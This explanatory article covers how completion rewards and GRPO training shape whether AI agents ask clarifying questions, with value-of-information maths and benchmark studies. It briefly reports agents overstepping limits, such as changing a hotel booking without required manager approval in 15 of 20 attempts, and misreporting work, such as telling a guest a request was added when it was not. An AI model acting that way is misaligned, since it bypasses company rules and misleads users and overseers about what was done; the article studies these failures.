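# Training AI agents to ask clarifying questions: how completion rewards favour guessing, and what changes it

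## How agents are trained to finish tasks, and what counts as asking

A clarifying question is one that an AI agent asks its user because the instruction left out something the agent needs to decide what to do. How readily an agent asks depends partly on its training, and a common training method gives agents little reason to ask.

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program carries out actions that the model specifies in its text. The model writes the name of a function and its arguments, the program runs the function, and the model reads the result as more text. These functions are called tools, and they might search files, run a command, look up a booking or issue a refund. The agent repeats this loop until it declares the work finished or runs out of steps. An episode is one training attempt at a task, from the first instruction until a program or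 a person scores the attempt.

An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does at each step, given what it has seen so far. For these agents, the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next action based on the instruction and every message and tool result since. Asking the user a question is one of these actions, and training can make it more or less likely.

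### A hotel booking and its score

ThinkingBox, a Microsoft environment for testing and training agents on office work, shows how an episode is scored. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes 507 tasks that run in it, covering shops, hotels, car insurance and internal support desks. Each task has starting records, a simulated user with a goal, tools, and a list of checks that the agent never sees. In the hotel tasks, the agent has 28 tools that only read records, 10 that change them, and 3,684 words of company rules to follow. A typical task takes about nine actions.

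When the episode ends, a program checks the records the agent left. Each check returns 1 or 0, and the score is the product of the results, so one failed check makes the score zero. An agent scores zero if it refunds the wrong customer, or if it makes the correct refund but also makes an unauthorised change. It receives no reward before the episode ends. This score is a single-episode completion reward, meaning that it depends only on whether the agent has finished the task correctly by the end of one episode.

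In an example from *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a traveller with a $1,450 booking wants a deluxe room instead of a suite, which company rules allow only once a manager has agreed. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B tried the task 20 times. In 15 of those attempts, it switched the room without approval, issued a refund and told the traveller it was done. After 50 steps of training on other tasks scored in the same way, it left the booking and its payments unchanged in all 20 attempts. The number of tasks on which it succeeded in all 20 attempts also rose, from 38 to 107 out of 507.

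The same arrangement exists in software. Each of the 89 tasks in *Terminal-Bench*, a benchmark of command-line work, comes with tests that verify the result, and a developer can use the results of such tests directly as a reward.

Developers like these rewards partly because a program does the scoring, so a million episodes need no human graders. The program accepts any route to the right result, so its writer doesn't have to list the acceptable ones. An agent also can't easily pass the check by claiming success. Microsoft reports a case in which an agent told a guest that it had added a request for a quiet room, but the field for special requests stayed empty. A grader who read only the conversation might have passed that attempt.

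### From scores to habits

Reinforcement learning uses scores to change a model's behaviour. A widely used version for language models is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the workhorse for training reasoning on rewards that a program can verify. GRPO compares attempts with one another.

The current model attempts one task several times, say eight. It picks its actions partly at random, so the attempts differ. Each receives a score. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread:

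advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight attempts pass. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The program then adjusts the model to make the actions in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. It limits how much a single update can change the model, and some versions add a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting point. The program then repeats the process with the next task.

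Older methods needed a second model to estimate how well an attempt should go. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that this model is typically as large as the one being trained, and that GRPO uses the group's average score instead. GRPO suits completion rewards because it needs only one number per attempt.

*SmartSnap* (2025) applies the formula to an agent's whole trajectory, the full record of what it did and saw. In the standard form, every token of an attempt gets the same value, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If an agent asks a question during an attempt that passes, training makes that question more likely, along with every other action in the attempt, whether or not the answer made any difference.

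Each attempt is also compared only with the others in its group. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this holds however many of the attempts were wrong. This matters for asking because a model that never asks a question produces no attempt in which asking could score higher than the rest.

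### Complete tasks, incomplete requests

An automatic check has to contain the right answer before the episode starts, which encourages task writers to give instructions that settle everything. ThinkingBox is meant to have agents gather missing facts, but even it excluded tasks with ambiguous goals or outcomes that could not be verified. This is sensible for a fair test, but it means that any information missing from a ThinkingBox request has one correct value, written down in advance.

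Most agent benchmarks leave the user out. Li, Ko and colleagues compare ThinkingBox with earlier benchmarks, including SWE-bench for code repair, WebArena for websites and AppWorld for phone-style apps. Of the earlier ones, only τ-bench and its successor involve dialogue with a user. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) argue that coding tests such as HumanEval, which give a model a self-contained description and run its code, encourage it to guess what the user meant because the scoring doesn't penalise guesses. Developers' private training tasks may differ from these benchmarks, but *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly reports that existing training pipelines give a model little guidance on clarification.

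*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real sessions between programmers and coding agents from public software projects. Anthropic's Claude Code, which accounts for most of the sessions, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after roughly 46% of their prompts, with corrections, rejections or reports that something had failed. Pushback includes crash reports, and no question would have prevented an ordinary bug, so these rates don't prove that the agent should have asked more. The programmers had also opted in to having their sessions logged, so they are probably keener on these tools than most programmers.

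For *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had annotators read 100 of the same sessions. In 56%, the opening instruction omitted something that later turned out to be necessary. But the annotators judged that the agent could have used what it already had, such as the project's files or an error message, to infer about 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. That figure may be too high, because a requirement looks obvious once somebody has stated it. Even so, an agent can find much of what instructions leave out by looking more closely at the project instead of asking. Questions probably couldn't have uncovered some of the rest, because users often find out what they want only when they see a first version.

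The paper's running example is a request to add a retry module to a checkout page that keeps timing out. The request logs show that a payment that timed out has usually gone through, so an agent that follows the request literally charges customers twice. The user does not know this, so asking them would not reveal it. On 64 tasks of this type, the success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. GPT-5.6-Sol, for instance, fell from 64% to 11%. The agents could question the user, but the answers came from someone with the same partial understanding.

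### Four ways to respond to a gap

Sometimes only the user can fill a gap in the instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of an agent with access to a user's computer that is told to clean up the desktop, misunderstands the task, and deletes all the files. An agent that does this without consulting the user has guessed, because it chose one reading of the instruction and acted on it.

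The agent could have asked a clarifying question instead, such as "Should I put the old files in folders or in the bin?" An agent that asks this has not yet decided what to do and will use the answer to choose.

An agent makes a confirmation request after it has decided what to do. For example, it reports that it is about to delete 140 files and asks whether to go ahead. This protects the user from an irreversible mistake, which is very valuable, but the agent learns little from the answer. If the user says no, the agent knows only that they didn't want the files deleted, and must still find out what they did want. Clarifying questions and confirmation requests both end in a question mark, so a researcher who only counts question marks will credit an agent with clarifying when it has only sought permission.

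The agent could also state an assumption and get on with the work. It sorts everything into folders, deletes nothing, and reports that it took "clean up" to mean "sort". Strictly, this is still guessing, since the agent chose an interpretation without asking, but the user can see the guess and reverse it. When reversing is easy, this will often be the best of the four responses, because it takes almost none of the user's time.

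Finally, the agent can refuse by replying that the request is too vague and stopping. This achieves very little when a detail is missing, because the desktop is still untidy and the user doesn't know which detail to supply. Refusal is appropriate when the rules forbid what the user wants, and in some ThinkingBox tasks the correct result is to turn down an ineligible request.

The hotel booking did not call for a clarifying question, because the traveller had said exactly what they wanted. The agent lacked a manager's approval, which the traveller could not give.

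OpenAI's guidance allows more than one of these responses. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among OpenAI's guidelines for models. OpenAI expects agents to fill in details on their own while carefully controlling side effects. The October 2026 revision asks models to go beyond the literal instruction while staying faithful to what the person intends. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, that includes checking when a person might not endorse their own request on reflection, and seeking clarification as needed. A human assistant could follow such advice, but a training program can't use it directly, because training requires a numerical score for each attempt and "when appropriate" doesn't provide one.

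### Somebody to ask

An agent can learn from asking only if something answers. People are too slow and expensive for thousands of practice episodes, so developers use a simulated user, which is a language model or fixed program that holds the missing information and answers the agent's questions during training or testing. In ThinkingBox, the simulated user opens with a fixed request and reveals further facts only when the agent asks for them. It is cooperative and never changes its mind, so it is easier to deal with than most real users. ClarEval uses a script with set rules so that every model gets the same answers. The agent must not be able to read the user's private information or the grading code, or it could look up the answer instead of asking. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* states this requirement for its version of ThinkingBox.

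The agent also needs a way to reach the user. In ThinkingBox, it writes a message. Other environments provide an ask tool, a function the agent can call mid-task to question a real or simulated user. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the ask tool is one of eight, alongside those for reading files, running experiments and submitting the work. An ask tool also makes the agent easier to study, because each question gets a separate entry in the log.

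An agent that has a user to ask can under-ask, meaning it asks less than the value of the answers justifies, or over-ask, meaning it asks more. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) observed both in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* Given a vague query, language models often settled on one reading and gave a confident wrong answer. When the researchers tried to fix this with instructions in the prompt, the models either asked for clarification on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

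An agent that acts too early may send the wrong email or delete the wrong records, and some tool actions cannot be undone. If it asks too much, it hands work back to the user who wanted to delegate it. Asking more questions also doesn't reliably improve the results. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a small, 8-billion-parameter model trained to question a simulated user before programming work began. The model matched GPT-5's performance on that task while asking 41% fewer questions.

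The ask rate is the share of tasks in which an agent asks at least one question. By itself, it doesn't show whether the agent asks in the right tasks. A rate of 30% could come from an agent that asks in exactly the 30% of tasks that call for a question, or from one that asks at random. Developers need to know how to train an agent to ask when the answer is worth the interruption and otherwise keep working, and how to test whether the trained agent does this.

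## Working out when a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to improve the result enough to justify the user's time and effort in answering. In decision theory, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) make a similar comparison for information that can be bought, and show how to calculate the most a decision maker should pay for it.

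Suppose a user tells an agent with access to a company's database to "delete the duplicate customers". The user could mean records that share an email address or records that share an account number, and the two rules pick out different records. The agent estimates a 60% chance that the user meant email address and a 40% chance that they meant account number. A right result is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

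If the agent acts now, its best choice is to match by email, with an expected result of 0.6. If it knew what the user meant, it would choose correctly either way and get 1. The difference, 0.4, is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

EVPI = expected result when the agent knows the truth before acting − expected result of the best single action without knowing it

No question about the duplicates can be worth more than this, since an answer can at best reveal the truth. The agent should then allow for the chance of getting no useful answer, and compare what is left with the question cost:

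ask if: chance of a useful answer × EVPI > question cost

The penalty for each question represents the user's time and attention, measured in the same units as the result. A penalty of 0.1 means that the user would accept up to ten questions to turn a wrong deletion into a right one. With that penalty and a user who always knows the answer, the agent should ask.

### Stakes, confidence and users who don't know

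Suppose instead that a wrong deletion destroys records the company can't recover, and counts as a loss of 2. Matching by email then has an expected result of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. The answer raises this to 1, so it is worth 1.2, three times as much as before, although the agent's uncertainty hasn't changed. This figure assumes that the agent has to delete something. If it can leave the database alone for a result of 0, that is better than guessing, and the answer is worth 1.

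Better evidence, by contrast, makes a question less worth asking. Suppose a wrong result is again worth 0, but the agent finds a company policy that defines duplicates by email, which raises its confidence to 95%. Guessing now has an expected reward of 0.95, so an answer would add only 0.05, half the 0.1 penalty for asking. The agent should guess, even though it will be wrong one time in 20.

Some users can't answer the question, perhaps because a colleague set up the database. If the user has a 50% chance of knowing which field matters, and the original probabilities of 60% and 40% still hold, the question is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. That still outweighs the burden of 0.1 that the question puts on the user whether or not they know the answer.

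Many developers use a simpler rule and have the agent ask whenever its confidence is below a fixed threshold. But the right threshold varies with the situation. With a penalty of 0.1 for asking, it is 90% in the original case, about 97% when a wrong deletion loses 2, and 80% when the user can answer only half the time.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in practice in *Value of Information*, where they compared fixed thresholds with an agent that calculates the value of each question. One task was to identify an animal from a list of 100, for a reward of 1, and another was to diagnose one of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. Each question deducted 0.05 from the reward in both tasks. In the diagnosis task, the agent that calculated each question's value kept asking for several rounds after the fixed-threshold agent had stopped. The best threshold also changed with the size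 of the deduction. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 0.9 when each question deducted 0.01 and 0.5 when each deducted 0.10.

### Answers that change nothing

Real answers are often partial or unreliable, so Dong and colleagues use a more general calculation. For each answer the user might give, the agent works out what its beliefs would be and the value of its best action given those beliefs. It averages these values, weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the value of its best action now.

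If the user names the wrong matching rule 10% of the time, an agent that follows the answer is right 90% of the time, and the question is worth 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If the user is right only 60% of the time, the question is worth nothing. When such a user says "email", the agent does what it would have done anyway. When they say "account number", the agent's belief shifts to 50% for each reading, so it gains nothing by switching.

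*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds permission to this account. An answer has positive information value only if it changes what the agent believes, what it may do, or what its later actions are worth. A confirmation request can therefore be worth making even when the agent learns little from it, because a yes allows the agent to do something it otherwise couldn't.

A question can also be worthless even when its answer would tell the agent a lot. Information gain measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty, and *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* uses a measure of this kind to rate clarifying questions. If the agent doesn't know which of 16 equally likely offices its user works in, learning the office would provide four bits of information, while learning the matching rule would provide slightly less than one. An agent that maximised information gain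 would therefore ask about the office, even though the answer has no bearing on the deletion.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on ambiguous factual questions. Two methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as one that calculated the value of each clarifying question, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many.

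Researchers applied the idea to choosing among questions well before language-model agents existed. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, describe someone who asks an Ubuntu forum for help with environment variables but leaves out some details. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good reply. Asking the make of the wifi card would be irrelevant, and asking whether the person runs one exact version and kernel would be too specific, because a "no" would hardly help. They score each candidate question by multiplying the probability of each possible answer by how useful the post would be with that answer added, then summing the results.

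They call this score EVPI, but it doesn't subtract the value of acting now. That value is the same whichever question the agent considers, so leaving it out doesn't change how the questions rank. Without it, though, the score can't determine whether to ask at all.

Rao and Daumé collected about 77,000 posts, each with a question and its answer, and trained their model on most of them. They tested it on 500 others, for which two human experts each picked the best of ten candidate questions. The experts rarely picked the same one, with agreement of 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.87 when one expert's pick only had to be acceptable to the other, and on half the posts both accepted more than three of the ten. An agent probably doesn't have to find the single best question, at least on technical problems like these.

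### Acting first and letting the user correct it

If the user will look at the result and can easily reverse it, the agent can also find out what they want by acting. Suppose it moves the duplicates to an archive instead of deleting them. If it guesses email, the user has to correct it 40% of the time. If it asks first, the user has to answer a question every time. Guessing is therefore better as long as a correction is less than two and a half times as much trouble for the user as a question. This depends on the user noticing the mistake, which they won't do if they never open the archive.

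Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether agents take the possibility of being corrected into account. In one version of their task, the agent's first answer ended the conversation. In the other, a simulated user could correct it. Their agent, REVOIR, compares the value of asking with the value of acting and perhaps being corrected. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, and the combined number of questions and corrections also fell. Both numbers rose under every other method they compared.

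### When during the task to ask

On a long task the agent also has to choose when to ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the value of a missing fact changes as the work goes on. The study used 84 task variants with something left out of the instruction, drawn from MCP-Atlas, where the agent uses software tools; TheAgentCompany, where it does office work at a simulated company; and SWE-Bench Pro, where it repairs code. The missing item could be the goal (what to deliver), an input (where the data is), a constraint (a rule or limit) or background context.

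The agent couldn't ask for the missing fact. The researchers supplied it by inserting a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format," 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the way through the run. They based these percentages on the average number of actions the same model needed with the full instruction. They also ran each task with the full instruction and with the fact missing throughout. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on all three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 only on MCP-Atlas. There were three attempts under each condition and 6,048 runs in all.

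The score is pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, which is usually higher than the success rate for a single attempt. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, an agent that succeeded 40% of the time would have a pass@3 of 0.78, and one that succeeded 16% of the time would have about 0.40.

| Benchmark and missing fact | Fact never given | Full instruction | Fact at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
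|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

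On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through the run was almost as good as having it from the start. By 30% most of the benefit was gone, and by 70% learning the goal no longer helped. Gulati and colleagues conclude that input information keeps its value until about halfway through the run. The MCP-Atlas figures support this only weakly, since the gain was 0.03 at both 30% and 50%.

Their explanation is that an agent gradually commits itself to its guesses. The value of a fact at any moment is at most its value at the start multiplied by the share of the work so far that doesn't depend on it. In one task the user wanted a file for a spreadsheet, and without further detail the models chose JSON instead of CSV. When the agent got the missing detail 10% of the way through, it produced CSV from the start. When the detail came halfway through, two of the three models had to throw away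 three to five actions, and by 90% all three had finished in the wrong format. A missing input does less damage because an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customers can often find it by looking through the database.

On the code-repair benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, late clarification helped. Goal information supplied at 90% of the run still gave 0.71, against 0.46 without it, and late input and constraint information also helped. These results conflict with Gulati and colleagues' claim, in their summary, that clarification after the half-way point leaves an agent worse off than never asking.

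The samples are small. The MCP-Atlas scores for missing goals come from 18 task-model pairs, so one extra success raises the score by almost 0.06, and the scores for missing context come from five pairs. Some SWE-Bench Pro scores were higher when the missing fact arrived late than when the agent had the full instruction. This is probably noise, though a fact in a separate message may also be harder to overlook. The only statistically significant gains came when the task was bound to fail without the missing goal or constraint, and all of them came within the first 30% of the run.

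The constraint result on MCP-Atlas is uninformative because knowing the constraint had no measurable benefit. Agents scored 0.12 both with the full instruction and without the constraint. On TheAgentCompany, where even fully informed agents mostly failed, goal information made no clear difference at any point.

The study also let models decide for themselves when to ask. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each worked through 100 sessions of incomplete TheAgentCompany tasks with an ask tool. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude asked in 23%, at about the half-way point, and Gemini never asked. The prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told the models to use the ask tool to get it. This strong hint probably raised the rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude, and it makes it more striking that Gemini never asked.

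Every session began with an incomplete instruction, so GPT-5.2's 52% ask rate isn't enough to support Gulati and colleagues' description of it as an over-clarifier. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of sessions, compared with 11% for Claude, but this may reflect worse questions or simply worse office work. It is also uncertain whether the models asked too late, because the evidence for an early window for goal questions comes mainly from MCP-Atlas, and these sessions used a different benchmark, on which goal information didn't measurably help.

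Waiting can also help, because the agent may find the answer itself. In the customer database, it can read the tables before committing to an approach, and might discover that half the records have no email address. The best time to ask is often after a quick investigation but before the first action that depends on the answer.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out this trade-off with Bayes' rule, which updates a probability as evidence arrives. The helper is a stronger model, not a user, but much of the mathematics carries over. If the agent has to choose between seeking help now and finishing alone, and its own remaining work costs nothing, it should seek help when:

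its chance of success alone < the helper's chance of success − cost of help ÷ cost of an error

This gives the 90% threshold from the customer example when the helper is always right, the penalty for asking is 0.1 and the penalty for an error is 1. If the error penalty is 3, the difference between gaining 1 and losing 2, the threshold is again about 97%.

This simple rule doesn't account for what the agent might learn by carrying on. In Shaikh's simulation, an agent that followed a version of it sought help in 68% of cases, usually at the first step, and 93.4% of its final answers were right. An agent that allowed for the value of waiting sought help in 40% of cases, and 96.0% of its final answers were right.

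### Where the probabilities come from

A real agent doesn't know that the chance is 60%, and the evidence suggests that agents judge their own prospects poorly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three leading models attempted 100 hard coding tasks and then estimated, from the finished code, whether each attempt had worked. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 22% of the time and predicted 77%, GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded 35% of the time and predicted 73%, and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 27% of the time and predicted 61%. The models often became less confident as they worked, but their confidence fell about as much when they were succeeding as when they were failing.

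*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that web search made agents more overconfident, while running code made them less so, presumably because a crash clearly shows that something is wrong.

These figures concern the chance of success, but an agent can fail at a clear task because it is difficult. To decide whether to ask, the agent needs to know how likely it is that it misread the request. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) prompted agents to rate their confidence of success separately from their uncertainty about the request, and to ask whenever that uncertainty reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Half the test tasks had details removed. On household tasks, the average score for asking in the right tasks was 73% higher with separate ratings than with a single confidence rating.

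The ratings still weren't probabilities that an agent could put into the formula. On the household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked in 48% of the incomplete tasks with the threshold at 0.5, and in 4% with it at 0.75. DeepSeek-v3.2 did best at 0.75, asking in 98% of the incomplete tasks. The extra ratings also seemed to distract the agents a little. Average task success across all the benchmarks was 27.0% with the ratings, compared with 28.6% for the plainest prompt.

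The decision rule can tolerate a good deal of error in the agent's confidence. In the original customer example, with a penalty of 0.1 for asking, the agent should ask at any confidence from 50% to 90%. If it believes 75% when the truth is 60%, it still correctly asks. If it believes 95% when the truth is 60%, it skips a question worth 0.4 and avoids the 0.1 penalty, for an average net loss of 0.3. If it believes 60% when the truth is 95%, it loses only 0.05, because it takes the 0.1 penalty for an answer worth 0.05. With these numbers, the loss from overconfidence is six times the loss from underconfidence.

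Shaikh proves in general that when an agent follows the simple rule, its average loss from misjudging its chances is at most the penalty for an error times the average size of the misjudgement. The loss is greatest when the agent is confidently wrong. When Shaikh made 30% of the failures in the simulation look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent sought help less often.

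Developers can correct some of this overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues found that telling a model to look for bugs before giving its estimate lowered its overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. Adjusting GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates afterwards to fit known results worked much better, cutting the average gap between predicted and actual success from 0.42 to 0.01. But the adjustment barely improved how well the estimates separated good attempts from bad ones. An agent corrected in this way might accurately estimate that it misreads 40% of requests but be unable to identify which ones, so it would ask about nearly all of them or nearly none.

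Training may help agents predict when they will fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes agents trained using GRPO with a reward for stating confidence that matched the task's outcome. They became better at recognising early which tasks they would fail, without succeeding less often, but generally not at recognising which attempts at the same task would fail. Recognising which tasks will fail is probably more useful for deciding when to ask, since a missing detail is missing from every attempt. The clearest results come from fairly small models in text-based games, and a test on a shopping site was inconclusive.

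Agents that calculate the value of a question from rough estimates already do fairly well. In Dong and colleagues' method, a language model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, predicts the answers to each candidate question, and re-estimates the probabilities after each answer. Its estimates were reasonable for animals and worse for diseases, but the method still matched or beat the best alternatives, which the researchers had tuned for each task, in 18 of 20 conditions. With a penalty of 0.05 per question in the combined animal and disease game, it scored 5.01 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, against 3.65 for the best alternative.

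The method did worse when the penalty for asking was high. At 0.20 per question, the best policy was to ask nothing and score 0, but the method kept asking and scored −0.96. The agent in the experiments also chose from a ready-made list of questions and actions, whereas an agent in real use has to think of its own.

REVOIR writes its own questions. It proposes several things the user might mean, scores them against the conversation, and simulates the user's answers to several possible questions. Its tests used only simulated users. In a simulated kitchen, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of those preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions asked about five times as many and satisfied 44%. REVOIR also did about six points better than an agent that always asked.

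REVOIR calculates the value of each question as if no other question will follow, so an agent using it can ask too few. Suppose a wrong deletion would be ruinous, and the agent needs to know both how to match the customers and which copy to keep. Neither answer alone makes it safe to delete anything, so each question has a value of zero. The agent asks neither, although the two answers together would let it finish the job.

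Giving an ordinary reasoning model more time to think didn't have the same effect as calculating the value of a clarifying question. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above its low setting, it asked for very little clarification. The model seemed to use the extra reasoning to write a better answer to its first interpretation of the original question.

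## Why a completion reward with no user favours guessing

What an agent learns about asking depends largely on what happens when it asks a question in training. There may be nobody to answer, the task may leave nothing worth asking, or a simulated user may answer, with or without a deduction from the agent's score. The task of deleting duplicate customers shows how the agent scores in each case.

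### When nobody answers

Suppose many training tasks have the instruction "delete the duplicate customers". The correct rule is to match records by email address in 60% of them and by account number in the other 40%. There is no user to answer questions, so if the agent asks which rule to apply, the episode ends with the duplicates still in the database and the agent scores 0.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a task where matching by email is correct. Five match by email, two match by account number, and one asks a question. The scores are five 1s and three 0s, with an average of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.48. Each right guess has an advantage of about +0.77 and each wrong guess about −1.29. The attempt that asks also gets about −1.29, because it scored 0, the same as deleting the wrong records.

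*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, also divides each attempt's total contribution by its length. An attempt that stops at a question is short, so training pushes down the probability of each word in the question more strongly than that of each word in a long attempt that ended in a wrong deletion.

When matching by account number is correct, two of the same eight choices pass. The account-number guesses get an advantage of +1.73, while the email guesses and the question get −0.58. Averaged over both kinds of task, the advantage is +0.23 for matching by email, −0.08 for matching by account number and −1.01 for asking, so training moves the model towards matching by email, the more likely reading, and away from asking questions.

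Under these rules, a question earns the lowest possible score, so its advantage is negative whenever another attempt passes and zero when none does. Training discourages asking most where guessing works well. The advantage of a question is −2.65 if the other seven attempts all guess right, but only −0.38 if one does. On tasks where a guess usually fails, and an answer would help most, the model learns to avoid questions more slowly, but training still never encourages it to ask.

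A more lenient environment might return a message that no user is available and let the agent continue. The question then wastes a step or two and barely affects the score.

### When the task is complete

Now suppose the instruction is "delete customer records that share an email address, keeping the oldest". Asking a question gains the agent nothing here. If the question ends the episode while the other seven attempts pass, the attempt that asked has an advantage of −2.65. If somebody answers, the agent learns nothing new and passes like the others, so every attempt has an advantage of zero.

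When a task includes all the information the agent needs, not asking is correct. But an agent that never asks behaves the same on these tasks as one that asks only when something is missing, so both earn the same score. Training only on complete tasks therefore does not favour the agent that asks when it needs to.

### When a simulated user answers

When the simulated user always knows the answer and asking carries no penalty, an attempt that includes a question ends in the right deletion. In a task where email is correct, the attempt that asks and the five that guess email all pass and get +0.58. Asking does better than guessing email only when account number is correct, in which case it gets +1.29 and the email guesses get −0.77. The model therefore has to train on both kinds of task to learn that asking is better than its most common guess.

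When a user answers questions and asking carries no penalty, a completion reward also encourages the agent to ask about things it could have found out itself. If a company policy gives the agent 95% confidence that email is correct, asking still raises its expected score by 0.05. Even if the policy gives a definite answer, reading it might take six steps and asking only one, which is an advantage when steps are limited.

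A simulated user can also encourage bad questions. In early experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, the simulated user revealed the next part of its goal when asked "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", and the agent soon asked little else. The reward in those experiments included a bonus for information gained, but a pure completion reward with no penalty for asking would not prevent this either.

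The developer can instead deduct 0.1 for each question. An attempt that asks and then succeeds scores 0.9, while a guess's average score equals its chance of being right. Asking scores higher on average only when the chance of a wrong guess exceeds 0.1, the same 90% confidence threshold as in the value-of-information rule.

The table gives the average advantage of each choice on the incomplete instruction, assuming that of every eight attempts, five match by email, two match by account number and one asks a question.

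| What happens to a question | Match by email | Match by account number | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers, and the episode ends | +0.23 | −0.08 | −1.01 |
| A user answers for free | +0.04 | −0.52 | +0.86 |
| A user answers, and the score falls by 0.1 | +0.06 | −0.49 | +0.69 |

Small penalties have a problem that the last row doesn't show. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, so when every attempt scores nearly the same, it magnifies tiny differences. Suppose the model now matches by email almost every time, and a group contains seven email guesses and one question. If email is correct, the scores are seven 1s and a 0.9. The standard deviation is 0.033, so the question gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had failed outright. If account number is correct, the question is the only success and gets +2.65.

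These two advantages cancel out when each is equally common. Training therefore discourages a lone question whenever the favourite guess is right more than half the time, including at 60%, where asking raises the expected reward by 0.3 even after the penalty. Cutting the penalty to 0.01 doesn't change this, because the division removes the difference in scale. Without the division, the two advantages are −0.0875 and +0.7875, and the break-even point returns to 90%. A developer who adds a small penalty when training a model that rarely asks could therefore eliminate questions that would have raised the expected reward despite the penalty.

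### Lucky guesses

Two attempts at deleting duplicates can leave the customer database in the same state. In one, the agent read in the company policy that duplicates are records with the same email address, then deleted them. In the other, it guessed that definition and deleted the records without checking the policy. The test checks only the database, so both attempts score 1, and training reinforces guessing as well as checking.

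*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, sums up the approach as "check the destination, skip the path". The drawback is that the score doesn't show how the agent reached the result. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing benchmarks for this, because an agent that happens to guess a missing requirement correctly scores as well as one that asked.

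In a parallel case from mathematics, *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a small model that was rewarded only for correct final answers and often reached them through faulty reasoning. Its success rate on competition problems was much lower when the reasoning also had to be correct.

There is a good case that this matters less than it seems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that a reward for the final answer favours sound reasoning, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often and so earns more over many problems. The same should hold for the customers. An agent that reads the policy is right 95% of the time and one that guesses is right 60% of the time, so training should gradually favour reading the policy, even though individual guesses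 get rewarded.

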